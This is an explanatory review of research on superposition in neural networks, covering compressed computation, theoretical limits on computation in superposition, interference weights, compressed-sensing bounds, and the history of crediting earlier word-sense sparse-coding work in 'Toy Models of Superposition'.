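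*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The original network stored its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions weren't quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The network's target was x + ReLU(x), but the residual stream supplied (I − M)x instead of x, where M describes the leakage. The neurons therefore had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx.

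When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. That solution has an average loss of about 0.083 per feature, because it ignores half of the features and each ignored feature has a loss of 1/6. For small M, the network's advantage grew with the size of M. To test whether leakage had helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, they continued training a network on clean targets after first training it with leakage. Its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. They couldn't fully explain how the network used the leakage, but the evidence that it did is strong.

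A change to the loss does produce sharing on this task. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either make errors of 1 and 0 on two features, or 0.8 on both. The first option has the lower total squared error (1 against 1.28), but the second has the lower total when errors are raised to the fourth power (0.82 against 1). Their network learned only half of the 100 functions with squared error, but learned all of them about equally well with fourth powers. The best solution without sharing had a fourth-power loss about 26 times higher.

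Each feature in this network activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output layer reads each feature from roughly the same neurons that the feature activates. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size. The second feature's output was the strongest every time. They also built networks by hand using codes that assign features to overlapping sets of neurons in this way, and the best had a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's.

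This is much better evidence than polysemantic neurons alone, because the comparison uses the same data and rules out the obvious alternatives. It also raises the question of why the 2022 absolute-value network shared neurons despite training on squared error. That network had a ReLU and a bias at each of its 100 outputs, so its 40 hidden neurons weren't its only nonlinear units. This may be an important difference, because the output ReLUs and biases could filter out interference.

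### How much a layer can compute

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues objected that the 2022 toy models involved "almost no computation". They studied a harder task, universal AND. The inputs are m features that are each on or off, and the network must output whether both features are on for every pair. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

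Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are on. To test whether two features are both on, the network averages the neurons connected to both. If both are on, every one of these neurons fires. If not, a neuron fires only when one of the pair and another feature in its subset are on, or when two other features in its subset are on. Few features are on at once, so this is rare and has little effect on the average.

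For a fixed error, the number of neurons this needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, but the growth rate is a poor guide to the number needed in networks of realistic size. The proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, where ε is the allowed error. Ignoring constants, that is more than five million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as with one neuron per pair of features. A better proof might give a smaller number.

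Hänni and colleagues extended the method to inputs already in superposition and to deep networks, using extra layers to remove accumulated errors. A network of width d can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width d^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that a linear read-out can detect the AND of any pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A researcher could therefore find a concept in a network's activations even if the network never learned or used it.

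In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit proved the first upper limit on computation in superposition. A layer can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons, n, but for a broad class of tasks it can compute only about n²/log n. Ignoring constants, the limit for 10,000 neurons is around ten million features, compared with about a million for the method of Hänni and colleagues. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to the limit.

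The limit comes from a counting argument. Suppose a network must be able to output its m input features in any chosen order, with the order set only by its weights. There are m! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits. With 16 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would need about 1,075 rows and columns.

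This limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large class. A single task with a regular structure can need a smaller network. For example, the method of Hänni and colleagues computes universal AND with a network smaller than the limit when the inputs and outputs aren't in superposition. The toy-models paper suggests that real networks noisily simulate much larger sparse ones, and the result still puts a rough upper limit on how much larger those could be. Both theories assume that features are on or off and that few are on at once.

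### Interference weights

If two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between those features also interfere. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrated this by reinterpreting WᵀW in the basic 2022 model as a table of connections from each input feature to each output feature. Ideally, every feature would connect only to itself. The other connections are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions.

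They trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where only 100 of the 10,000 connections are wanted. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the wanted connections were strong in both, but the interference weights were unrelated. They had seen similar patterns in a small language model.

In that example the wanted weights are the largest, so discarding small weights would work. This method fails in a second toy model because the wanted and interference weights overlap in size. The network in that model must imitate a layer with many different connections instead of copying its input.

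A more reliable test is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises. But ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, too many to test one at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly tried measures that need less computation, such as how often a connection has an effect and how large its average effect is. These looked promising for finding the connections that most affect the loss, but they described all their results as preliminary.

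They hoped that safety researchers could mostly ignore interference weights, which don't help the network do its task, but they weren't fully convinced because interference could let an attacker disturb one feature through many others. In the basic toy model, Elhage and colleagues had found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input did more than three times as much damage once superposition formed, and that the damage closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

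## Compressed sensing: the theory the authors used knowingly

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector, one whose entries are mostly zero, from fewer measurements than it has entries. The basic toy model has nearly the same task, which is to compress a list of feature strengths and then reconstruct it. Elhage and colleagues already called superposition "very closely related" to compressed sensing in the first version of the toy-models paper, and they proved a theorem about the connection in an appendix.

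### Fewer measurements than unknowns

In compressed sensing, a measurement is a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Normally, n unknown entries require n measurements. Donoho (2006), in *Compressed Sensing*, showed that certain classes of images with n pixels need only about n^(1/4) × (log n)^(5/2) measurements, up to a constant factor. Ignoring the constant, a million-pixel image needs about 22,000. Few pixels in a photograph are zero, but a standard transformation such as the wavelet transform can make the image nearly sparse, with most of its entries close to zero. Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, wrote that the theory goes against the common wisdom about collecting data.

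In the toy model's notation, the measurements are h = Wx, where x has n entries, h has m, and W is the measurement matrix. When m is smaller than n, infinitely many vectors x give the same h. Suppose x has three entries and the columns of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If h is (1.2, 1.6), then x could be any of these, among others:

| Candidate x | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
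|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing the candidate with the smallest sum of squares is easy, but it spreads the signal over all three entries. Searching for the candidate with the fewest nonzero entries would give the right answer, but it takes too long for large vectors. For example, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 active entries out of 10,000. Compressed sensing instead minimises the sum of absolute values, or L1 norm. Standard methods can do this efficiently, and in this example the result is also the sparse vector.

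### When recovery works

Candès and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, found conditions under which L1 minimisation always succeeds. They wanted to correct errors in transmitted data, and the sparse vector was the list of errors. Their central condition, the restricted isometry property, requires W to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every x with at most k nonzero entries

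A k-sparse vector has at most k nonzero entries. If δ were 0 for k = 2 or more, the columns of W would be perpendicular and have length 1. When δ is small, the columns behave almost this way, but only in combinations of at most k columns.

If δ is below 1 for 2k-sparse vectors, this property prevents two different k-sparse vectors from having the same measurements. If they had the same measurements, W would map their difference to zero, which can't happen because the difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. In the three-column example, δ is 0.8 for pairs of columns, so the measurements identify any vector with one active entry. They can't always identify a vector with two, since (1.2, 1.6, 0) gives the same measurements as (0, 0, 2).

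L1 minimisation needs a somewhat stricter condition, and Candès and Tao proved that large random matrices almost always satisfy it if the vector is sparse enough. When there were half as many measurements as entries, their proof covered vectors with up to 0.023% of entries active, but recovery in their experiments was exact up to about 17%. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* extends the guarantee to noisy measurements and to vectors that are only approximately sparse.

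### Almost perpendicular directions

Elhage and colleagues' second mathematical reason for finding superposition plausible was that exponentially many almost perpendicular directions fit into a high-dimensional space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) includes a short proof. Each of n vectors has m coordinates, and each coordinate is set to 1/√m or −1/√m at random. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of m random signs, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so if n is below exp(mμ²/4), there must be a set of n vectors in which no dot product exceeds μ in absolute value.

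With 10,000 dimensions and μ = 0.1, this guarantees about 72 billion directions. With 1,000 dimensions, it guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular directions that already exist. The exponential growth is useful only when mμ² is fairly large.

The result also limits interference only between pairs of features. If ten other features are active and each has a dot product of 0.1 with a feature's direction, their false signals can add up to 1, as much as the feature itself would produce at full strength. To keep the total below 0.1, each dot product must be below 0.01. For a million features, the formula then requires about 550,000 dimensions instead of 5,500. In general, controlling interference this way requires a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n, where k is the number of active features and n is the total number of features.

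The worst case is rare because random false signals mostly cancel. Ten active features in 10,000 dimensions typically produce a total false signal of about 0.03. A network trained to minimise its average loss can therefore use more features than this guarantee allows, though it then makes large errors on a few inputs.

### What the first version borrowed

Besides the general idea, the first version of "Toy Models of Superposition" took four things from compressed sensing.

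The first is a justification for reading features out with Wᵀ. The columns of W can't all be perpendicular when there are more features than dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote that they expected W to be "almost orthonormal" in Candès and Tao's sense. In trained networks, W often isn't. In an antipodal pair, with W = [1, −1], W maps the vector (1, 1) to zero, so the restricted isometry property fails as soon as two features can be active. The pair still works because of the ReLU and the nonnegative feature strengths, neither of which is part of the property's definition.

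Another footnote compares two measures of interference. The linear model's loss adds up the squared dot products between features, while compressed sensing often uses coherence, the largest absolute dot product between any two columns. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these are essentially two ways of measuring the size of the same list of numbers, but the results can differ greatly. A feature with one antipodal partner has a sum of squares of 1, and so does a feature with 100 neighbours at dot products of 0.1. The coherence is 1 in the first case, the worst possible value for unit vectors, and 0.1 in the second. The ReLU network often learns the antipodal arrangement, despite its worse coherence.

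The paper also borrowed a lower bound on the number of dimensions from compressed sensing and compared its phase changes with those in that field. For large random matrices, recovery almost always succeeds on one side of a boundary and almost always fails on the other. Candès and Tao's experiments roughly locate this boundary. With half as many measurements as entries, recovery worked with up to about 17% of the entries active, and with three-quarters as many, up to about 34%.

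Elhage and colleagues called this parallel "suspicious" but left the connection open. The compressed-sensing boundary concerns recovery of the whole vector, whereas the toy model's phase change is in how training treats a single feature. The phase change also appears with only two features and one dimension, while the compressed-sensing boundary becomes perfectly sharp only as the number of dimensions grows without limit.

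The acknowledgments suggest that the authors used this theory knowingly. The authors thank Alex Dimakis, Piotr Indyk and Dan Yamins for advice on how the results might relate to their fields. Indyk co-wrote the paper behind the lower bound, and Dimakis co-wrote another compressed sensing paper that the authors cited. They also credit two team members, Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain, with clarifying the connection to compressed sensing.

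Elhage and colleagues also listed four ways in which their problem differs from standard compressed sensing:

- The toy model must reconstruct its input with one linear layer and a ReLU, while compressed sensing can solve an optimisation problem for each input.
- Compressed sensing usually limits the number of nonzero entries, while the toy model sets the probability that each entry is zero.
- Compressed sensing requires a measurement matrix with suitable properties. The toy model learns its matrix and may ignore many inputs to make others easier to recover.
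- The toy model's features differ in importance, so it may recover some accurately and others badly or not at all.

### The lower bound at fixed sparsity

Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, studied recovery methods that work for every vector x, whether or not it is exactly sparse. The total absolute error must be within a constant factor of the error of the best k-sparse approximation to x. Methods with about k log(n/k) measurements were already known, and Do Ba and colleagues proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor:

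m = Ω(k log(n/k))

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain that the bound applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing power. It therefore also applies to a single ReLU layer that meets the same guarantee.

The requirement to handle approximately sparse vectors is essential. For exactly k-sparse vectors without noise, 2k measurements are enough in principle, because any 2k columns of a typical matrix with 2k rows are linearly independent, so by the earlier argument no two k-sparse vectors have the same measurements.

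To apply the bound to the toy model, Elhage and colleagues replaced k with a multiple of (1 − S)n, the average number of active features. If we ignore the constants, the bound for 10,000 features is:

| Sparsity S | Active features k | k ln(n/k) | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,303 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 460 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 69 | 145 |

The table omits the constants, so it can be used to compare rows but not to find the actual number of dimensions required. Using the average for k also makes the figures too low for inputs with more active features than average. At a sparsity of 0.999, about one input in 600 has more than 20 active features, and setting k to 20 would raise the figure from 69 to 124.

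At a fixed sparsity, the number of features that the original bound allows is proportional to m, with a ratio that depends on the sparsity. This is because k grows with n. At a sparsity of 0.999, doubling the number of features from 10,000 to 20,000 doubles k from 10 to 20 and leaves n/k at 1,000, so k ln(n/k) doubles from 69 to 138. If k is fixed instead, the bound seems to allow exponentially many features. With k fixed at 10, going from 10,000 features to a million raises k ln(n/k) only from 69 to 115.

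Elhage and colleagues considered this good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. They were less pleased that the bound allows superposition to increase dramatically as features become sparser, and hoped this was an artefact of the proofs.

The linear relationship doesn't really depend on the more advanced theorem. The lecture notes give m ≥ k as an easy lower bound, and k is already proportional to n at fixed sparsity. The theorem adds only the factor ln(1/(1 − S)), which is about 6.9 at a sparsity of 0.999. However, the relationship depends on every feature being equally common. If a language model's additional features are increasingly rare, the number active at once could grow much more slowly than the total.

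### The appendix theorem

*Toy Models of Superposition* tries to apply the lower bound rigorously in an appendix. It allows separate weights for compression and reconstruction, so the network is T(x) = ReLU(W₂W₁x − b). The theorem is that if T(x) is always within a small distance ε of x, and W₁ has the restricted isometry property, then m = Ω(k log(n/k)).

The proof turns the network into a compressed-sensing algorithm:

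1. Run the second half of the network on the measurements y = W₁x to get an approximate reconstruction.
2. Keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. If the reconstruction is accurate enough, these are the entries that are active in x.
3. Adjust the values of those k entries until they match y exactly.

For example, suppose x is (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0) and the network outputs (0.86, 0.03, 0.47, 0.02). With k = 2, the second step keeps the first and third entries. The third step finds the values of those entries that reproduce y, which are 0.9 and 0.5. Since the procedure is a valid recovery algorithm, the lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues should apply.

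The accuracy assumption is strong. No network with fewer hidden dimensions than inputs can accurately reconstruct every x, so the theorem must be about sparse x. The proof also requires ε to be smaller than the (k+1)th largest entry of x, which is zero when x is k-sparse. The authors probably meant the kth largest entry, which is the weakest active feature. Even then, active features in the toy data can be arbitrarily weak. With ten active features, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is weaker than 0.01, and an error of that size could hide it.

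Trained toy models don't need to satisfy either assumption, because they minimise average error and so can fail badly on rare combinations of features. When both features in an antipodal pair are active, the weaker one's output is 0, and the second step could not be used to detect that it was active. The restricted isometry property also fails for antipodal pairs, and it fails for any network that drops a feature, because the dropped feature's column has length zero.

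The lower bound may also follow from the restricted isometry assumption on W₁ alone, because a sufficiently strong version of that property already makes stable recovery by L1 minimisation possible, whatever the rest of the network does. The theorem is best understood as a limit on networks that store every feature well enough for a general method to recover it, which is more than the toy model is meant to do.

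### A higher price for a simple read-out

The bound is also likely to be too loose for a network that does meet such a standard, because it allows any decoding method. Garg and colleagues worked out how much is lost by using a linear read-out instead. They distinguished linear representation, where features are stored as directions, from linear accessibility, where a dot product can recover each feature. The toy-models paper had largely treated linear accessibility as a benefit of linear representation.

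Garg and colleagues proved that linear read-outs need at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(n/k) dimensions to work to a fixed accuracy on every input with at most k of n features active. About k² log n dimensions are enough. For 10,000 features with 10 active, ignoring constants, this lower bound is about 300 dimensions, compared with 69 for compressed sensing.

The proof uses a table of how strongly each feature's read-out responds to every other feature:

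1. The table's rank can't exceed m, because every signal passes through m dimensions.
2. A table with ones on its diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k, where ε is the allowed error.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are many such pairs. Some read-out must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
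4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If those k features are active together, the false signal exceeds ε.

A bias and an activation function don't change the result much. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for features that are either on or off when the decoder is a linear layer followed by an increasing function, as in the toy model. Such a function can't separate two inputs that the linear layer puts in the wrong order. This version of the bound requires k below √n, so at a fixed sparsity of 0.999 it covers fewer than a million features.

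The extra factor of k is needed to guarantee a correct read-out on every input. If a network with random feature directions only has to work on most inputs, cancellation reduces the requirement to roughly k log n. This fits the scaling that Guo and colleagues found in their large toy models. The k² bound therefore matters more for reliability, or when an attacker can choose which features appear together, than for average performance.

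Garg and colleagues also showed that features can be readable even when their directions are far from perpendicular to each other, as long as each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to the read-out directions of the other features. They constructed examples by adding one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector to every read-out direction. Two features can then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, and still be easy to tell apart. In their proof, this increases the number of dimensions by a factor of up to 256, but the number still grows at the same rate with k and n.

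This freedom disappears if feature and read-out vectors must all have lengths close to 1. The toy model nearly imposes this condition by using the same weights for both, so its features are nearly perpendicular partly because of that design choice. A language model can learn separate weights for writing and reading a feature.

### Restricted isometry as a hypothesis about language models

The toy-models paper used the restricted isometry property as an assumption in a theorem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, made its lower bound part of a hypothesis about real models. They hypothesized that a model's representations are sparse, nonnegative combinations of fixed feature directions, and that no combination of up to 2k directions shrinks below a fixed fraction of its expected length.

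If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, these assumptions make the set of features essentially unique. No other set can describe the representations exactly while using fewer features per input. A set with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many on some inputs. Peng and colleagues also proved that a smaller set, trained only to approximate the representations, should recover the most common true features.

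They tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. If the theory is right, autoencoders of different sizes should learn many of the same features. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the overlap was usually zero and never above 15%.

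These results are better evidence for stable features than a single large autoencoder could provide, because the theory predicted which features should persist. They are only indirect evidence for restricted isometry, since autoencoders could also agree by picking up the same regularities in text. Restricted isometry would fail in a model that stored features in antipodal pairs, because the two directions cancel when both features are equally active. The theory therefore rules out, for language models, the arrangement that the 2022 toy models used most readily.

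## Word-sense coding and other older ideas: what was known and what was credited later

In 2016, a group at Princeton argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for those meanings. They called this "linear superposition" and used an algorithm to separate the meanings. Elhage and colleagues discussed compressed sensing in the first version of the toy-models paper, but not the Princeton work, which was the closest earlier work on neural networks. In the current version, they call it the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

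### Several meanings in one vector

Word-embedding methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each spelling one vector. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, and many researchers thought one vector couldn't capture all three. They trained a separate vector for each sense instead. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the ordinary vector already contains the senses:

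v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

The weights α are nonnegative. Each sense vector is the one that training would have produced if somebody had labelled every "tie" in the text with its meaning. (Sanjeev Arora, the first author, is not the Arora of the 2026 study of neuron circuits.)

It's surprising that such a simple sum comes out of a nonlinear training method. The explanation rests on a simplified model of how text arises:

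1. Each short stretch of text has a topic vector c. A word w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), so words whose vectors point towards the topic are more likely.
2. In this model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it.
3. Suppose "tie" means clothing in 75% of its occurrences and a drawn match in the other 25%. The average over all its contexts is then 0.75 times the average for clothing contexts plus 0.25 times the average for sports contexts.
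4. A linear function preserves weighted sums, so v_tie ≈ 0.75v_clothing + 0.25v_match.

The weights are therefore the relative frequencies of the senses.

Arora and colleagues tested this with artificial words whose senses were known. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word, and trained a vector for it. The cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

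For real words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. It would be about 0.1 for a random vector and the closest combination of three other random vectors in 300 dimensions. The artificial words are the cleaner test because their true sense vectors are known, but they combine randomly paired words, whereas the real senses of a word are often related.

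### Atoms of discourse

The formula alone doesn't reveal a word's senses, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making words share directions. The clothing sense of "tie", for example, should use the same direction as "trousers" and "blouse". They searched for m unit vectors A_j that could approximate every word vector using at most k of them at a time:

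v_w = Σ_j α_{w,j}A_j + error

This is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used in neuroscience to explain how the visual cortex represents images. The algorithm, k-SVD, finds both the directions and each word's coefficients.

Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and settled on about 2,000 directions, with at most five for each word. They called these directions atoms of discourse because most seemed to correspond to a topic. One atom is closest to words such as "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook", and another to words such as "membrane" and "mitochondria". The five atoms for "spring" concern beginnings, car suspension, flowers, creeks and climate. Those for "tie" include clothing, goalless matches, electrical wires and, mistakenly, opera singers. The method often made such mistakes in a word's last one or two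 atoms.

Allowing more atoms per word worked less well because some coefficients became too small to distinguish from noise. In a rough calculation, if a word vector of length 1 is an equal mixture of five perpendicular atoms, each has a coefficient of about 0.45. If the 2,000 atoms were random directions in 300 dimensions, the largest false signal from an unrelated atom would be about 0.2, the same size as each true coefficient in a mixture of 25 atoms.

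To choose the number of atoms, the researchers ran the algorithm several times from different random starting points. The sets of atoms overlapped so much that combining two of them and merging duplicates left about as many atoms as in one set. This is decent evidence that the atoms reflect regularities in the word vectors, but it doesn't show how many word senses there are. WordNet lists far more senses than the 2,000 atoms, so many senses must share an atom. The researchers also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

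They then invented a test called the police lineup. A person or program receives a word such as "bat" and 20 groups of eight related words, and must pick the groups that describe real meanings of the word. The test covered 200 words with 704 senses. When the program chose four groups, about 65% of its choices were correct and it found about 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were non-native English speakers performed similarly.

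On standard tests, the method was competitive but not clearly better than its rivals. In a test of word similarity in context, its correlation with human ratings was 0.652, while the best method, which trained a separate vector for each sense, scored 0.657.

### From words to faces

Gabriel Goh extended the approach in 2016 to vectors that represent whole inputs, such as images. In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, he used a network that compresses photographs of faces into vectors and reconstructs the photographs from them. He found a set of atoms with k-SVD, then wrote each face's vector as a sum of a few atoms. He considered the resulting reconstructions respectable for most faces, and the same atoms could describe faces outside the training data. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) reports that Goh also applied sparse coding to an image-captioning system.

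This was an important extension because word embeddings are a special case. A model with one vector per spelling has to combine the meanings of "tie", but a face autoencoder doesn't have to combine particular facial features. However, even if a few atoms can approximate a vector, the network itself may not use those atoms.

The 2018 paper applied sparse coding to sentence vectors and also tried imposing sparsity during training, because a dense vector may be hard to separate afterwards. Elhage and colleagues faced the same choice in 2022 between preventing superposition and decoding it later. Templeton's undergraduate thesis, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (2020), applied sparse coding to word vectors to make each dimension easier to interpret.

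### How much of the 2022 theory was already there?

Arora and colleagues had already described several central parts of the theory. They represented word vectors as sparse sums of feature directions, with almost seven directions per dimension. Each word uses at most five of the 2,000 directions, so the average feature density, in the toy-models paper's terms, is at most 0.0025. The algorithm allowed negative coefficients, but most were positive, similar to the nonnegative feature strengths in the toy data.

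The 2,000 atoms match the modern definition of superposition because they outnumber the 300 dimensions. The word "superposition" alone doesn't establish the connection, since a vector can sum two meanings of "tie" without needing more features than dimensions. Two perpendicular meanings fit easily in 300 dimensions.

But word embeddings have no privileged basis, so Arora and colleagues' work couldn't explain why one neuron detects curves while another responds to both cats and cars. It also didn't include a nonlinearity that the network could use to filter out interference. An external algorithm separated the senses after training.

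The earlier work mainly lacks a theory of when superposition occurs. The 2016 theorem predicts how strongly each sense contributes to a word's vector, but not whether a network will drop a feature, give it its own dimension or make it share one. The 2022 phase diagrams address this question. The toy models also have known features, while the atoms come from fitting a model to data. However, Arora and colleagues had evidence from embeddings trained on real text, which the toy models couldn't provide.

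### What changed after publication

In a copy of the toy-models paper dated September 21, 2022, a week after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of "two separate origins" of the idea of superposition in neural networks. One was the study of polysemantic neurons, which led to the hypothesis in *Zoom In*. The other was *Superposition of many models into one*, a 2019 paper by Brian Cheung and colleagues.

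Cheung and colleagues asked whether one set of network weights could hold several completely independent models. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an earlier skill when it trains on a new task. In their work, whole models share the same weights, whereas superposition usually refers to single features sharing space. In the current version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues relate the two by treating each model as a set of highly correlated features, similar to their own experiment with two sets of correlated features.

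The September copy doesn't mention Arora's or Goh's work on sparse coding. The current version begins its history with that work and says that the study of polysemantic neurons developed in parallel. It also adds sections on sparse coding and on connections that readers pointed out after publication. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for referring them to "valuable related work we originally missed".

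Both versions present the main contribution as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in neural networks, but the current one adds that superposition here is the "ground truth" of a model, not just "a useful post-hoc interpretation". This fairly describes what the toy models added to the word-sense work, and the authors may have written it with that work in mind.

Both versions also propose using sparse coding to find features in a trained network. The September copy calls this a "relatively standard" problem, so the authors already knew the technique. The later version adds that other researchers had tried it.

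### The SoLU page

The SoLU page, dated June 27, 2022, complicates this account. In its discussion of related work, Elhage and colleagues credit Arora with closely related ideas and Goh with elaborating on them. If this passage was on the page from the start, the team knew about the work eleven weeks before publishing the toy models paper.

The authors have edited the page since June 2022 and labelled several additions "Update", "Caveat" or "Follow-Up". The passage about Arora has no label, and a labelled follow-up comes shortly after it, as though added to existing text. This is some evidence that the page credited Arora from the start.

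Other evidence suggests that the SoLU page was edited later. The same part of the page mentions vector symbolic architectures, a family of models from theoretical neuroscience, which the toy-models paper lists among the connections that readers pointed out after publication. Chris Olah helped draft both papers. If he had credited Arora in June, it would be odd to write in September that the team knew of two origins and leave Arora out. The SoLU page has no label marking an edit, but this doesn't prove much, because the authors also rewrote the history in the toy-models paper without labelling the change.

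A later edit seems somewhat more likely, but settling the question would require a full copy of the page from summer 2022.

Goh's involvement is another reason for caution. He had applied Arora's method to neural networks years earlier, he co-wrote *Zoom In*, and the September copy thanks him for detailed feedback on the toy-models draft. He may have influenced how the others thought about superposition, although no text shows that he did.

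The toy-models paper originally omitted the word-sense work from its history and added it later, whichever date is right for the SoLU passage. The definitions and main experiments were already in the September copy, so the later credit didn't change the argument. The date of the SoLU passage matters only for judging whether the authors knew about the word-sense work when they left it out.

### Ideas from neuroscience and disentanglement

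The September copy already drew on several older ideas besides compressed sensing. The toy data assume that features are sparse, and Elhage and colleagues supported this with a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field on natural images. At that point they used its premise but not its algorithm. The current version also cites Olshausen's early work as a classic method of sparse coding. (Olshausen co-wrote the Cheung paper too.)

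Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers reverse the usual neuroscience application of sparse coding. Neuroscientists treat neurons as the sparse code for an image, while interpretability researchers treat the neurons' activations as dense data and look for a sparse code behind them.

Both versions also use an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 paper *Local vs. Distributed Coding* to separate two meanings of "distributed representation". Suppose a group of on-off neurons must represent 16 items, made from four shapes and four colours:

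- A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each item.
- A code with separate features uses eight neurons, four for shapes and four for colours.
- A binary code uses only four neurons, because four on-off values have 16 combinations.

People have called both the eight-neuron code and the four-neuron code distributed. In the toy-models paper's terms, the eight-neuron code is decomposable, while the four-neuron code corresponds to superposition because it represents more items than it has neurons.

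The binary code works only if one item appears at a time. If a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, showing both could activate three neurons and produce 0111, the code for a third item. Elhage and colleagues thought their work differed notably from the neuroscience they had read because it emphasized how often features occur together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also compares superposition with disentanglement. In 2013, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for representations that separate the underlying factors behind the data. Later researchers tried to train image generators in which each coordinate controls one factor, such as rotation or lighting. These methods often assume that a few important factors explain the data. Superposition could make it difficult to give each factor its own coordinate if a generator also relies on many rare features that matter only collectively.

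A footnote gives a more specific reason. Some generators are designed on the assumption that their internal vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, but their sum becomes closer to Gaussian as more are added, so the assumption could make a model more likely to use superposition.

### Connections that readers supplied

Vector symbolic architectures represent symbols as long vectors and manipulate them with arithmetic. Like superposition, they rely on nearly perpendicular directions.

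A frame generalises a basis and may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that the triangles in their toy models are what mathematicians call the Mercedes-Benz frame. If we take the dot product of any unit vector in the plane with each of the triangle's three vectors and add the squares, the total is 3/2. Along (1, 0), for example, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, and along (0, 1) it is 0 + 3/4 + 3/4. Because the vectors are spread evenly in this way, each feature in a triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3. Elhage and colleagues could therefore have used existing terms from frame theory to describe some of the geometry they discovered by experiment.

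| Strand | When the toy-models paper cited it | What it did in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | September 2022 | Made superposition plausible, justified the read-out and supplied a lower bound |
| Linear-network theory | September 2022 | Supplied the formula for feature benefit and interference |
| Olshausen and Field | September 2022, with a second role later | Supported the assumption of sparse features, then served as an early example of sparse coding |
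| Thorpe on neural coding | September 2022 | Helped distinguish decomposability from superposition |
| Disentanglement | September 2022, expanded later | Served as a comparison |
| Superposed models | September 2022 | Served as a separate origin of the idea |
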